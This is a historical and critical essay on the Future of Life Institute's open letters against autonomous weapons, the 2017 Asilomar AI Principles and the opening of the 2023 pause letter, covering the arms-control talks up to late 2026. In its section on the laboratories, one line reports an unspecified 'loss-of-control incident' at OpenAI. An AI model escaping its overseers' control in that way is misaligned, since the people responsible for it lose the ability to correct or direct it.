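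The letter warns that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" and the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. Sooner or later they would reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy a weapon well suited to assassination or to killing the members of one ethnic group.

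The signers spend little time on whether a robot would fight more or less humanely than a soldier. They mention briefly that replacing soldiers with machines would save the owner's troops but make it easier to go to war. Human Rights Watch had made a different case, which concerned accidents, such as a robot shooting a child who was holding a toy gun. Russell came to think that emphasizing accidents was a strategic mistake. In Geneva he had tried to appeal to governments' self-interest. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none of them would need a human supervisor, someone could launch them all at once. He concluded that they would be cheap weapons of mass destruction, which a country with an expensive army should not want invented.

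The signers say that few AI researchers want to build AI weapons, and compare them with chemists and biologists, who mostly do not want to turn their own sciences into weapons either. Chemists and biologists supported the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and physicists supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. The signers also worry that military uses could "tarnish their field" and cause a public backlash that would deprive society of some of AI's benefits. This is unusually candid self-interest for a humanitarian appeal, and it probably helped to get signatures.

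The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The 2017 Asilomar Principles include a milder sentence against an arms race in such weapons.

The comparison with chemistry and biology is important to the argument because the rest of it makes a ban sound hard to enforce. If anyone can build these weapons from ordinary parts, inspectors have no equivalent of uranium to look for. Biological weapons are a fair counterexample, since they were banned even though they do not need rare materials either. But by Russell's account, scientists were only part of the reason for that ban. American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966 to warn that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure, and renounced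 them in 1969. Russell had gone to Geneva to argue that autonomous weapons would also make the country less secure, but the Americans had not reached that conclusion in 2015.

The wording of the ban also drew criticism. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* pointed out that the word "offensive" seemed to permit defensive autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not accept. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main society for computer scientists, questioned the concept of "autonomous" and argued that information technology had been transforming warfare since the 1991 Gulf War and that AI was unlikely to be an exception. Heather Roff's grant from the Institute to study what "meaningful human control" should mean was only four weeks old. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* puts the grant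 at $104,000.

### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

The best-known reply, Evan Ackerman's "We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why", appeared the same week in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes it at length. Ackerman thought that nobody could prevent autonomous armed robots from existing, so people should try to make them ethical. He accused the signers of assuming that robots were more likely than people to cause unintended deaths. He argued that soldiers' rules of engagement come down to questions such as whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointing at you and whether someone has fired it, and that a robot with existing sensors could answer them. He also said that you should let a self-driving car drive if it were even 5% more likely to keep you safe than your own driving,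 and that people might similarly be morally obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties in war.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered in the same magazine within days. They pointed out a tension in this kind of argument, which requires both that trained soldiers of law-abiding countries follow the laws of war so badly that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would program their robots to follow those laws. Russell made a more general version of this objection in his later essay. Even if a robot is more accurate than a soldier, civilians benefit only if armies use robots in the same wars, against the same targets and about as often. If cheap weapons lead more people to fight more wars, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves.

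This seems right, so Ackerman could be correct about accuracy without weakening the letter's main claim. His doubt that a ban could work is harder to answer, and some people who sympathised with the letter shared it. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Gizmodo that he was sympathetic to a ban but found it hard to imagine how it could happen, because researchers could easily turn almost any AI work to military use.

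Gizmodo's writer had signed the letter and defended it on different grounds again. He thought Ackerman had overlooked the phrase "beyond meaningful human control", and imagined rival systems with greater-than-human intelligence trying to outwit each other at speeds that people could not follow. The letter contains no such scenario. Its organisers had kept worries about superintelligence out of it, as they had with the January letter, but in both cases a signer read them into the text.

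Other critics had worked on the subject for years. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was "not averse to a ban", according to Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015). But he wanted research to continue for now, because autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians and less property than human troops do. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Galliott, who also researched military robots, had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but had changed his mind. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, Walsh wrote that he disagreed profoundly but was pleased to have the argument.

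In October, Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh also wrote a joint response to him, and Tegmark (2015) thanked him in *Wallace defends AI weapons* for making his case publicly. The three organisers were willing to debate, but they had not found a way to persuade the governments that disagreed with them.

### Company founders write to the UN

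Two years later, on 20 August 2017, Walsh and others released another letter at that year's IJCAI in Melbourne, this time from the founders of AI and robotics companies. Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university that the Institute republished, counts 116 founders from 26 countries, but the Institute's own page lists 110 signatures. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, names Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman among the signers. Fortune (2017) adds founders and executives from the Danish firm Universal Robots, Canada's Element AI and France's Aldebaran Robotics.

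IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* called the founders' 2017 letter a follow-up to the 2015 letter with a new focus on industry. The founders said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their products into weapons. Russell and Walsh had addressed no one in particular in 2015, but the founders wrote to the CCW, whose members had just agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) welcomes that decision, congratulates the Indian ambassador who was to chair the group, and says that many of the founders' engineers are eager to give it technical advice. However, the UN had just postponed the group's first meeting until later in the year.

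The 116 company founders who signed the letter asked for less than the headlines suggested. They urged governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid the weapons' destabilising effects. Fortune called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, which said that the group wanted an international ban.

The Institute also paid for a film that year, *Slaughterbots*. Russell had grown tired of seeing articles on the subject illustrated with robots from the *Terminator* films, which made people think of science fiction. In the film, an arms manufacturer's chief executive demonstrates tiny armed quadcopters to an audience, and unknown attackers then use them against politicians and students. Russell showed it at the CCW meeting in November 2017, and it soon had millions of views. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction,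 saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### Vignard's complaint

The founders' offer of technical help was still only an offer in April 2018, when Vignard complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that scientists were staying away from the talks. Few national delegations included anyone with technical expertise in AI, yet the diplomats had to judge weapons whose behaviour depended on problems that AI researchers had not solved. These included how to explain why a system had chosen a target, and how to predict what it would do in surroundings its designers had not anticipated or when an enemy fed it deceptive data. Vignard thought only researchers could tell governments how much of this was still unknown.

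She compared scientists unfavourably with lawyers, who had worked out in detail which questions autonomous weapons raised for humanitarian law. Scientists could do something similar by attending as observers, who were often allowed to speak and organise events, or by joining their countries' delegations.

The criticism applies more to the thousands who signed the letters than to the people who organised them. Russell had spoken in Geneva before the letter existed, and he went back. Roff had addressed the April 2015 meeting too. Vignard acknowledged that researchers active in the campaign had done what she wanted. But signing an open letter makes it easy for everyone else to feel they have done their part. She was probably right that the talks needed a few dozen patient experts more than another ten thousand signatures.

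### A promise instead of a request

On 18 July 2018, at IJCAI in Stockholm, the Institute released the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. The pledge still calls on governments to create laws against these weapons, but it notes that no such laws exist, and its signers promise that they "will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. This promise was close to the code of conduct that Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch five years earlier.

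Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* (2018) reports that 150 companies and organisations and more than 2,400 individuals from 90 countries signed the pledge, and names Walsh as a co-organiser. Google DeepMind, University College London and the robot maker Clearpath signed as institutions. Fortune (2018) also lists Musk as a signer. The pledge began with far fewer signers than the weapons letter, which had about 12,700 just after its launch. One would expect fewer when signing demands more of people, although the difference might also reflect how widely the organisers advertised the pledge. The pledge did at least as well among people who worked in AI and robotics, since only about 1,700 of the early signers in 2015 were researchers in those fields.

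The organisers presented the pledge as a break with their earlier letters. Future Timeline (2018) quotes Tegmark as excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action". In its press release, the Institute called the pledge the first "concrete action" that AI leaders had taken against autonomous weapons after years of voicing concerns.

Unlike a company that has only asked for a ban, one that has promised not to build autonomous weapons can't later build one and say that the ban never came. Its own employees can also hold it to the promise. The signers no longer had to wait for Washington or Moscow to act. One of the companies, Lucid, went further than the text and said it would not allow anyone to use its AI for weaponry at all.

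The pledge relied on its signers to police themselves. It covered only lethal autonomous weapons, so a signer could keep selling AI to armed forces for other purposes, and people could disagree about what it meant to "support" a weapon's development. Arms manufacturers, which had the strongest reason to build such weapons, also had the strongest reason not to sign. A pledge by people unwilling to build these weapons could make them somewhat harder to build and more shameful to work on, but it could not stop a state that wanted them. The Future of Life Institute (2018) seems to have accepted this, since it reported that signers hoped their commitment would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. The CCW was to meet again in August.

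In late 2019 Tegmark also tried private talks, inviting supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Russell, who attended, had decided that restating one's position "more energetically" was no use against opponents who had all the power. The group considered banning only weapons below a certain size, which would rule out swarms of small killer drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

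### Geneva again, November 2026

CCW member states held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted them to start negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons that year, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they do so. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support, because the total includes states that were only open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

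The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still provided that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the mention of prohibitions. Løvold writes for a group that advocates a treaty, but other accounts agree about the outcome. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and the states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

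The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Some of what the signers predicted in 2015 has since happened. A 2021 UN report said Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020, apparently without a human choosing the targets. That was five years after the letter, so its forecast of "years, not decades" was good and the Russian ambassador's was poor. By 2022, Russell had counted more than a dozen countries developing such weapons. The Kalashnikov comparison has been less accurate so far. Activists at the 2026 conference said armed forces had used drones that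 strike independently in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale.

It is hard to credit the letters with much of what has happened in the talks. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, after a UN report and a campaign by Human Rights Watch, and before Russell and Walsh had written anything together. The weapons letter did come before the decision to create the expert group, and the publicity may have helped. Even the *Financial Times* supported a ban. But Russell, who had good reason to claim some credit, wrote in 2022 that policy advocacy, public outreach and expert discussions had "all yielded little progress so far". By then 30 countries had declared support for a treaty. The later figure of 98 is not quite comparable, since it includes undecided countries, and the use of drones in real wars may have persuaded more governments than the 2015 letter did.

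Most governments in the CCW already accepted that autonomous weapons needed new rules, and the few that did not could veto the rules whatever the experts thought. Johnson and Nixon could act on a warning from biologists because the United States could give up its own biological weapons without any other country's consent, but the governments meeting in Geneva could not give up autonomous weapons on Russia's behalf.

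The letters did more for the Institute's own position. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin. By then the Institute had spent eleven years on the subject, and its film, grants and lobbying presumably helped earn the invitation too.

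## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In the first week of January 2017, researchers who had won grants from the Institute met at Asilomar to report on their work. The Institute then held its second conference on the future of AI there. Like AAAI's panel in 2009, the Institute presumably chose the site with the biologists' meeting of 1975 in mind. When the Institute released the 23 principles that came out of the conference, the technology site GeekWire reminded readers of the "famous meeting" on biotechnology at the same place.

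### What the biologists had done

The biologists' subject was recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer class that she planned to copy genes from a monkey tumour virus inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor insisted that the experiment stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz became uneasy and gave up the project. By 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library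 of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The 1975 conference therefore had to decide whether to end the moratorium, and on what terms. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead if each experiment had containment to match its estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and used microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning toxin genes or growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful, a limit that an inspector could have checked by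 measuring the volume.

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) explains that the organisers drafted a statement on the third evening, and the participants then debated each section and voted by show of hands. The organisers also sketched a way to monitor compliance. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the recommendations. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant-DNA research, so it could withhold money from researchers who ignored the guidelines.

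The 1975 arrangement did not fully live up to its reputation. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Berg knew of the plan. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Historians have also criticised the participants for discussing little besides laboratory hazards. In 2000, many of the 1975 organisers returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting, where participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had made it hard to trust scientists to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan (2024) tell this story at some length in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical comparison of the 1975 and 2017 conferences. The companies developing AI were already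 among the richest in the world when the Institute borrowed the model.

### Five days in January

IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted about 150 people, close to the 155 at the 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan put the 2017 attendance at over 1,000, which must be a mistake. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

The Asilomar conference drew far more powerful people than the San Juan one had. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Hassabis and two other founders of DeepMind. The conference spent a whole afternoon on superintelligence, as in 2015, but also covered wages, privacy law and weapons treaties. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on the policy panel. Altman sat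 on the law panel with Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he was "completely star-struck" on the first night. The conference's rules discouraged participants from reporting who had said what, and the Institute posted recordings of talks only if the speakers agreed. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had kept their tapes in an archive but had let in 21 people from the news media.

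The AI researchers had an easier task than the biologists, because no AI research had been stopped and they did not have to decide what could safely resume. They also had no equivalent of the NIH. Google and Facebook paid for their own research, so no outside funder could threaten to cut them off. The Institute published its principles six years before it asked for a pause, while the biologists had paused before writing their rules.

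### Ninety per cent of the room

The Future of Life Institute said it wanted to find out what vision for AI the field shared, "should it exist". Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlaps. Before the conference they surveyed the guests, who suggested improvements and further principles, and they revised the list heavily in response.

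At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, added several and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of them.

The 90% threshold shows near-unanimous support for each principle, but it is much weaker evidence of support for the whole list. If 100 people voted, each principle could have had ten opponents and still passed. If the same ten people objected every time, the other 90 endorsed all 23 principles. But the list could have drawn as many as 230 objections in total, and 100 would be enough for every voter to have rejected at least one principle, so it is also possible that nobody endorsed the whole list. If each principle had ten opponents and people's objections to different principles were unrelated,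 about nine voters in 100 would have supported all 23 (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). The Institute's account does not give separate figures for each principle, so it is impossible to say which of these cases is closest.

The rule does guarantee that at least half the voters supported all five principles on longer-term issues, since these could have had at most 50 opponents between them. The five include one on existential risk and one on superintelligence. Eight years earlier, AAAI's panel had been sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. The Institute had chosen the guests, and voters could agree that a risk deserves planning without thinking it likely. Even so, the vote is better evidence of a change in the field than the signatures on the 2015 letter, which did not mention the subject.

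The method also favoured mild wording. If one version of a principle named a culprit or a deadline and another did not, people who disliked that detail could vote for the vaguer version. Opposition from 11 in 100 people would have eliminated a principle.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but objected to what one of them seemed to imply. Under principle 19, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because there is no consensus. Weld agreed, as a scientist who was against unjustified assumptions of any kind, but told the Institute that the principle "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that AI would very soon become superhuman. Weld was much more worried about people losing their jobs, and about terrorists using AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill by itself.

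Weld had a point about the wording of principle 19, which warns only against assuming that progress will stop somewhere. An even-handed version would also have warned against assuming that it won't. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville liked the principle for roughly the reason Weld disliked it. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and thought safety researchers should assume that AI would become as capable as possible. Both men are listed as signers.

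Other signers suggested milder changes. Rossi thought the principle on aligning AI with human values should cover systems that advise human decision-makers as well as highly autonomous ones. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who taught law at the University of Texas, expected AI to bring profound change before anyone would call it "advanced", the word principle 20 uses.

### Who has to do what

The participants sorted the principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5 are about research, including how to fund it and how researchers should treat one another. Principles 6 to 18 are about ethics and values, including safety, privacy, sharing the wealth that AI creates, and the use of AI in courts. Principles 19 to 23 are about longer-term issues. None of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination by name, although GeekWire pointed out that programs advising judges on sentencing had already caused controversy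 over race.

The principles nearly always use "should". Only three use "must", those on privacy and liberty, on catastrophic risks, and on systems that improve or copy themselves. A principle with either verb is of little use unless it is clear who has to act.

Principle 5 comes closest to giving someone a duty: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." If one laboratory tests a system for six months and its rival tests for one, the rival sells first. Each laboratory may therefore cut its testing even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Cooperation is the obvious remedy, but it requires each laboratory to know how carefully the others are testing, which companies tend to keep secret. The principle also assumes that safety standards exist. In 2017 AI had no equivalent of biology's four biosafety levels, so there was no common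 standard for judging whether a team had cut corners. The principle is also addressed to "teams", although their employers usually choose the release date.

Principle 18 states in full that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not name who is responsible for avoiding one. It also does not prohibit the weapons, so a country could build them without breaking the principle, provided that nobody raced to catch up. If somebody did, each side could blame the other. In the 2018 pledge, as Fortune reported, the statement that no machine should take the decision to kill begins with "We the undersigned", which makes clear who is making the promise. Walsh still signed the principles, but told the Institute that the race was already under way with "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

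Under principle 20, people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with "commensurate care and resources", because it might profoundly change life on Earth. The Institute quoted this principle in its 2023 pause letter. Principle 21 is stricter and requires that risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

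The biologists had used the same word in 1975, when Berg and colleagues called for "a commensurate scale of containment" and printed the scale. Principle 21 has no scale, so what counts as "commensurate" depends on what the reader already believes about the risk. A risk's expected impact is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. One person may think the chance of human extinction from AI is one in ten, and another one in a million. Both can accept principle 21, but the first will want to spend 100,000 times as much on prevention, and neither could show that the other had broken the principle. It could still be used to accuse a government that did nothing at all, which is roughly how the Institute used principle 20 in 2023.

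Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. This is the most ambitious principle, because it would exclude a military project or a company that wanted the benefits for itself. However, it concerns the builder's purpose, and few builders would disclose a bad purpose. It also doesn't specify who would decide which ideals are widely shared, and nobody could tell who had benefited until after the superintelligence was built.

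The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of autumn 2025 was firmer. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. Outsiders could at least try to check whether either condition held. According to the Future of Life Institute, more than 106,000 people had signed the statement by the spring of 2026.

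### The laboratories and the race

GeekWire counted more than 800 signers when it reported the principles' release. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), dated 31 January, gives a figure of over 1,500. About a third of the signers have been AI or robotics researchers, roughly twice the share among signers of the weapons letter.

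The signatories included two people in charge of leading laboratories, Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, and Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI. Altman, the other co-chair, and Amodei had attended the conference, but attending did not commit either of them to the principles.

For a few years it was hard to tell whether principle 5 had any effect, since the laboratories mostly competed by publishing papers. Then OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google rushed out a rival chatbot within months, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis to move faster. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

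None of this proves that anyone cut corners on safety, since a company can release products more often and still test each one thoroughly. The leaders also still said they took the dangers seriously. Hassabis and Altman both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. LeCun, who had given a talk at Asilomar, did not sign. In July 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety. This is the kind of active cooperation principle 5 recommends, though sharing good practice does not stop the forum's members from racing.

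In its newsletter of 1 August 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced that a "loss-of-control incident" had occurred at OpenAI, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for "a slowdown option". The employees' request suggests that the companies were not cooperating in the way principle 5 describes. The same issue promoted the Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. The Index, which the Institute had to build from outside the companies, is probably the closest thing the principles have to a monitoring system.

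Hassabis's record on weapons is mixed too. DeepMind's founders signed the 2018 weapons pledge. In February 2025 Google removed from its own AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that presented the change. This did not breach principle 18 or the pledge, both of which concern only weapons that choose their own targets, but it made an arms race a little harder to avoid.

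### Sacramento and Montpelier

In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles. A second California resolution, ACR 96 of 2023, reprints all 23 of them, according to the copy on LegiScan, a site that tracks US legislation. Such resolutions express an opinion and do not oblige companies to do anything, and no one could sue over them.

The legislators also made the support sound more impressive than it was. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) cites 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The Institute called the second group "others", and anybody could join it by filling in a form on the Institute's website. The two figures add up to 5,720, which was still the total on the Institute's page in 2026, although the page continued to invite signatures. Either nobody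 had signed for about three years or the Institute had stopped counting.

The Institute used the principles when it testified to legislators in Vermont in 2021. Such uses are a large part of the document's value to an organisation that wants to influence policy. A witness can present the 23 principles as the settled view of the field, and a busy legislator is unlikely to ask how many people at the conference had accepted all of them.

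The principles' wider influence is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute calls them "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. Blue and Hogan agree that they helped to set the agenda, and this is stronger evidence than the Institute's own opinion because Blue and Hogan think the principles harmful. Companies, governments and campaigners published many such lists over the next few years. The Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI be virtuous* (2020) reports that Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of them at Harvard, was struck by the "convergence around general themes". But writers with the same worries about privacy and safety may well produce similar lists without copying anyone.

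### Better words or better rules

Scholars of AI ethics have criticised these lists more harshly than legislators have. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) analysed several well-known statements of values for AI. They argued that the writers assumed that AI was coming and treated its ethics as a design problem for experts to solve. The writers rarely discussed whether a given system should be built at all, or the business interests behind it.

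Much of this fits the Asilomar Principles. According to the preamble, continued development of AI, guided by the principles, "will offer amazing opportunities". Principles 16 and 23 are partial exceptions. Under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and principle 23 sets conditions for building superintelligence. But no principle gives the choice to anyone outside the field.

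Blue and Hogan make the fullest case against the Asilomar Principles in particular. Some of their complaints concern wording. They point out that principle 12 gives people rights over the data "they generate", which seems to leave out data that others collect about them. This is a good point, and at least one supporter wanted the wider meaning. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told the Institute that AI builds a "persona" of each individual, and that people should control how this happens. Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they object to "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers because conflict is useful too, since a healthy exchange can include conflict.

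Their larger objection is that a rich and mostly white group met in private and spoke for humanity. They connect this with longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a moral priority. They argue that the conference's interest in future catastrophes drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. They say critics of the industry, including Meredith Whittaker, were "conspicuously absent". But Whittaker is in the conference photograph, and Crawford was on a panel. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union were also represented. Most of the critics they name do not appear on the guest list, however, and the public had no part in the drafting. A few critics at a meeting of 150 people also have little influence under a 90% rule, because they can block a principle only if they find a dozen allies.

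Blue and Hogan also quote a warning that Berg gave in 2008. Berg thought scientists at publicly funded institutions should respond early to worries about a new technology, because once corporate scientists dominated the research, "it will simply be too late." By that standard, AI was too late in 2017. Yi's history suggests that biology was not so early either, given the patent application, but in 1975 a public agency still held most of the money. Blue and Hogan see Google's later firing of its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as a sign of how little fine principles change a company's behaviour. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.)

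Some critics were friendlier, including Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had signed the 2015 weapons letter. He thought principle 18 was good but too narrow, because AI was becoming a tool of economic and political competition as well as war. In SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he wrote that unless the public knew what advanced AI systems were for and how they worked, it would have to "trust technology elites" to decide what the ambiguous principles meant.

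The best defense of the principles is that people in a new field need a shared vocabulary before they can write rules. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had doubted in 2015 that a weapons ban could happen, attended the conference and called it "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Economists, roboticists and civil-liberties lawyers had not previously had to agree on a statement about AI. The Institute described the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion", and did not claim they were a code of conduct. It opened web pages for that discussion, including one titled "Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?"

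The history of biology partly supports this reply. Berg organised a more general conference on laboratory hazards at Asilomar in January 1973, and the detailed rules came from the conference held two years later. But the biologists reached enforceable guidelines within about five years of Pollack's complaint to Berg. Five years after the Asilomar Principles, the AI laboratories had no common safety levels, no list of experiments to postpone and no funder able to insist on either. The principles may have made such measures easier to discuss, but they gave no one a reason to agree to them.

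Other organisers have since borrowed the Asilomar name. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at the same conference centre to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the conference's secretariat then adopted its own principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, presents them as the first statement of an "ongoing Asilomar Process", with research and implementation to follow.

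## The pause letter of March 2023

The researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreed that people should manage advanced AI with care, but they did not say who was responsible for doing so. In its March 2023 letter, the Institute said that the laboratories were responsible and were failing to do it.

### Two weeks in March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the new model could explain mathematical concepts and had passed a simulated bar exam. By then, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the head of Microsoft had announced that "a race starts today" when the company added a chatbot to its search engine, and Google had introduced a fast-track review to release AI products sooner. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* mentions other developments that worried people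 at the time: technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams, someone had leaked a Meta language model, and OpenAI had given GPT-4 plug-ins that let it interact more directly with the internet.

The Institute's staff wrote the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They consulted AI experts such as Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signers first heard of the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it.

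One of the letter's notes cites an ABC News interview of 16 March in which Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared" of AI, so the Institute seems to have finished the text less than two weeks before the letter became public. It can hardly have had more than two weeks to collect signatures, although Struckman and Kupiec believed that it had collected hundreds from researchers and people in the industry "weeks before" publication.

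A call to stop training large models would probably not have reached the 90% threshold at Asilomar. For the 2023 letter, a small group wrote the text and the Institute offered it for signature as it stood. This let the Institute ask for far more than before, but without the evidence of agreement that the Asilomar vote had provided.

The letter's page is dated 22 March, but the Institute held the text under an embargo, which lets journalists prepare articles if they promise not to publish before an agreed time. Somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text on an online forum, in *FLI open letter*, at 04:04 on 29 March. If that time is Universal Time, it was just after midnight on Wednesday in New York and still Tuesday evening in California. This would explain why Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* dates the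 publication to Tuesday, while Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, dates it to Wednesday.

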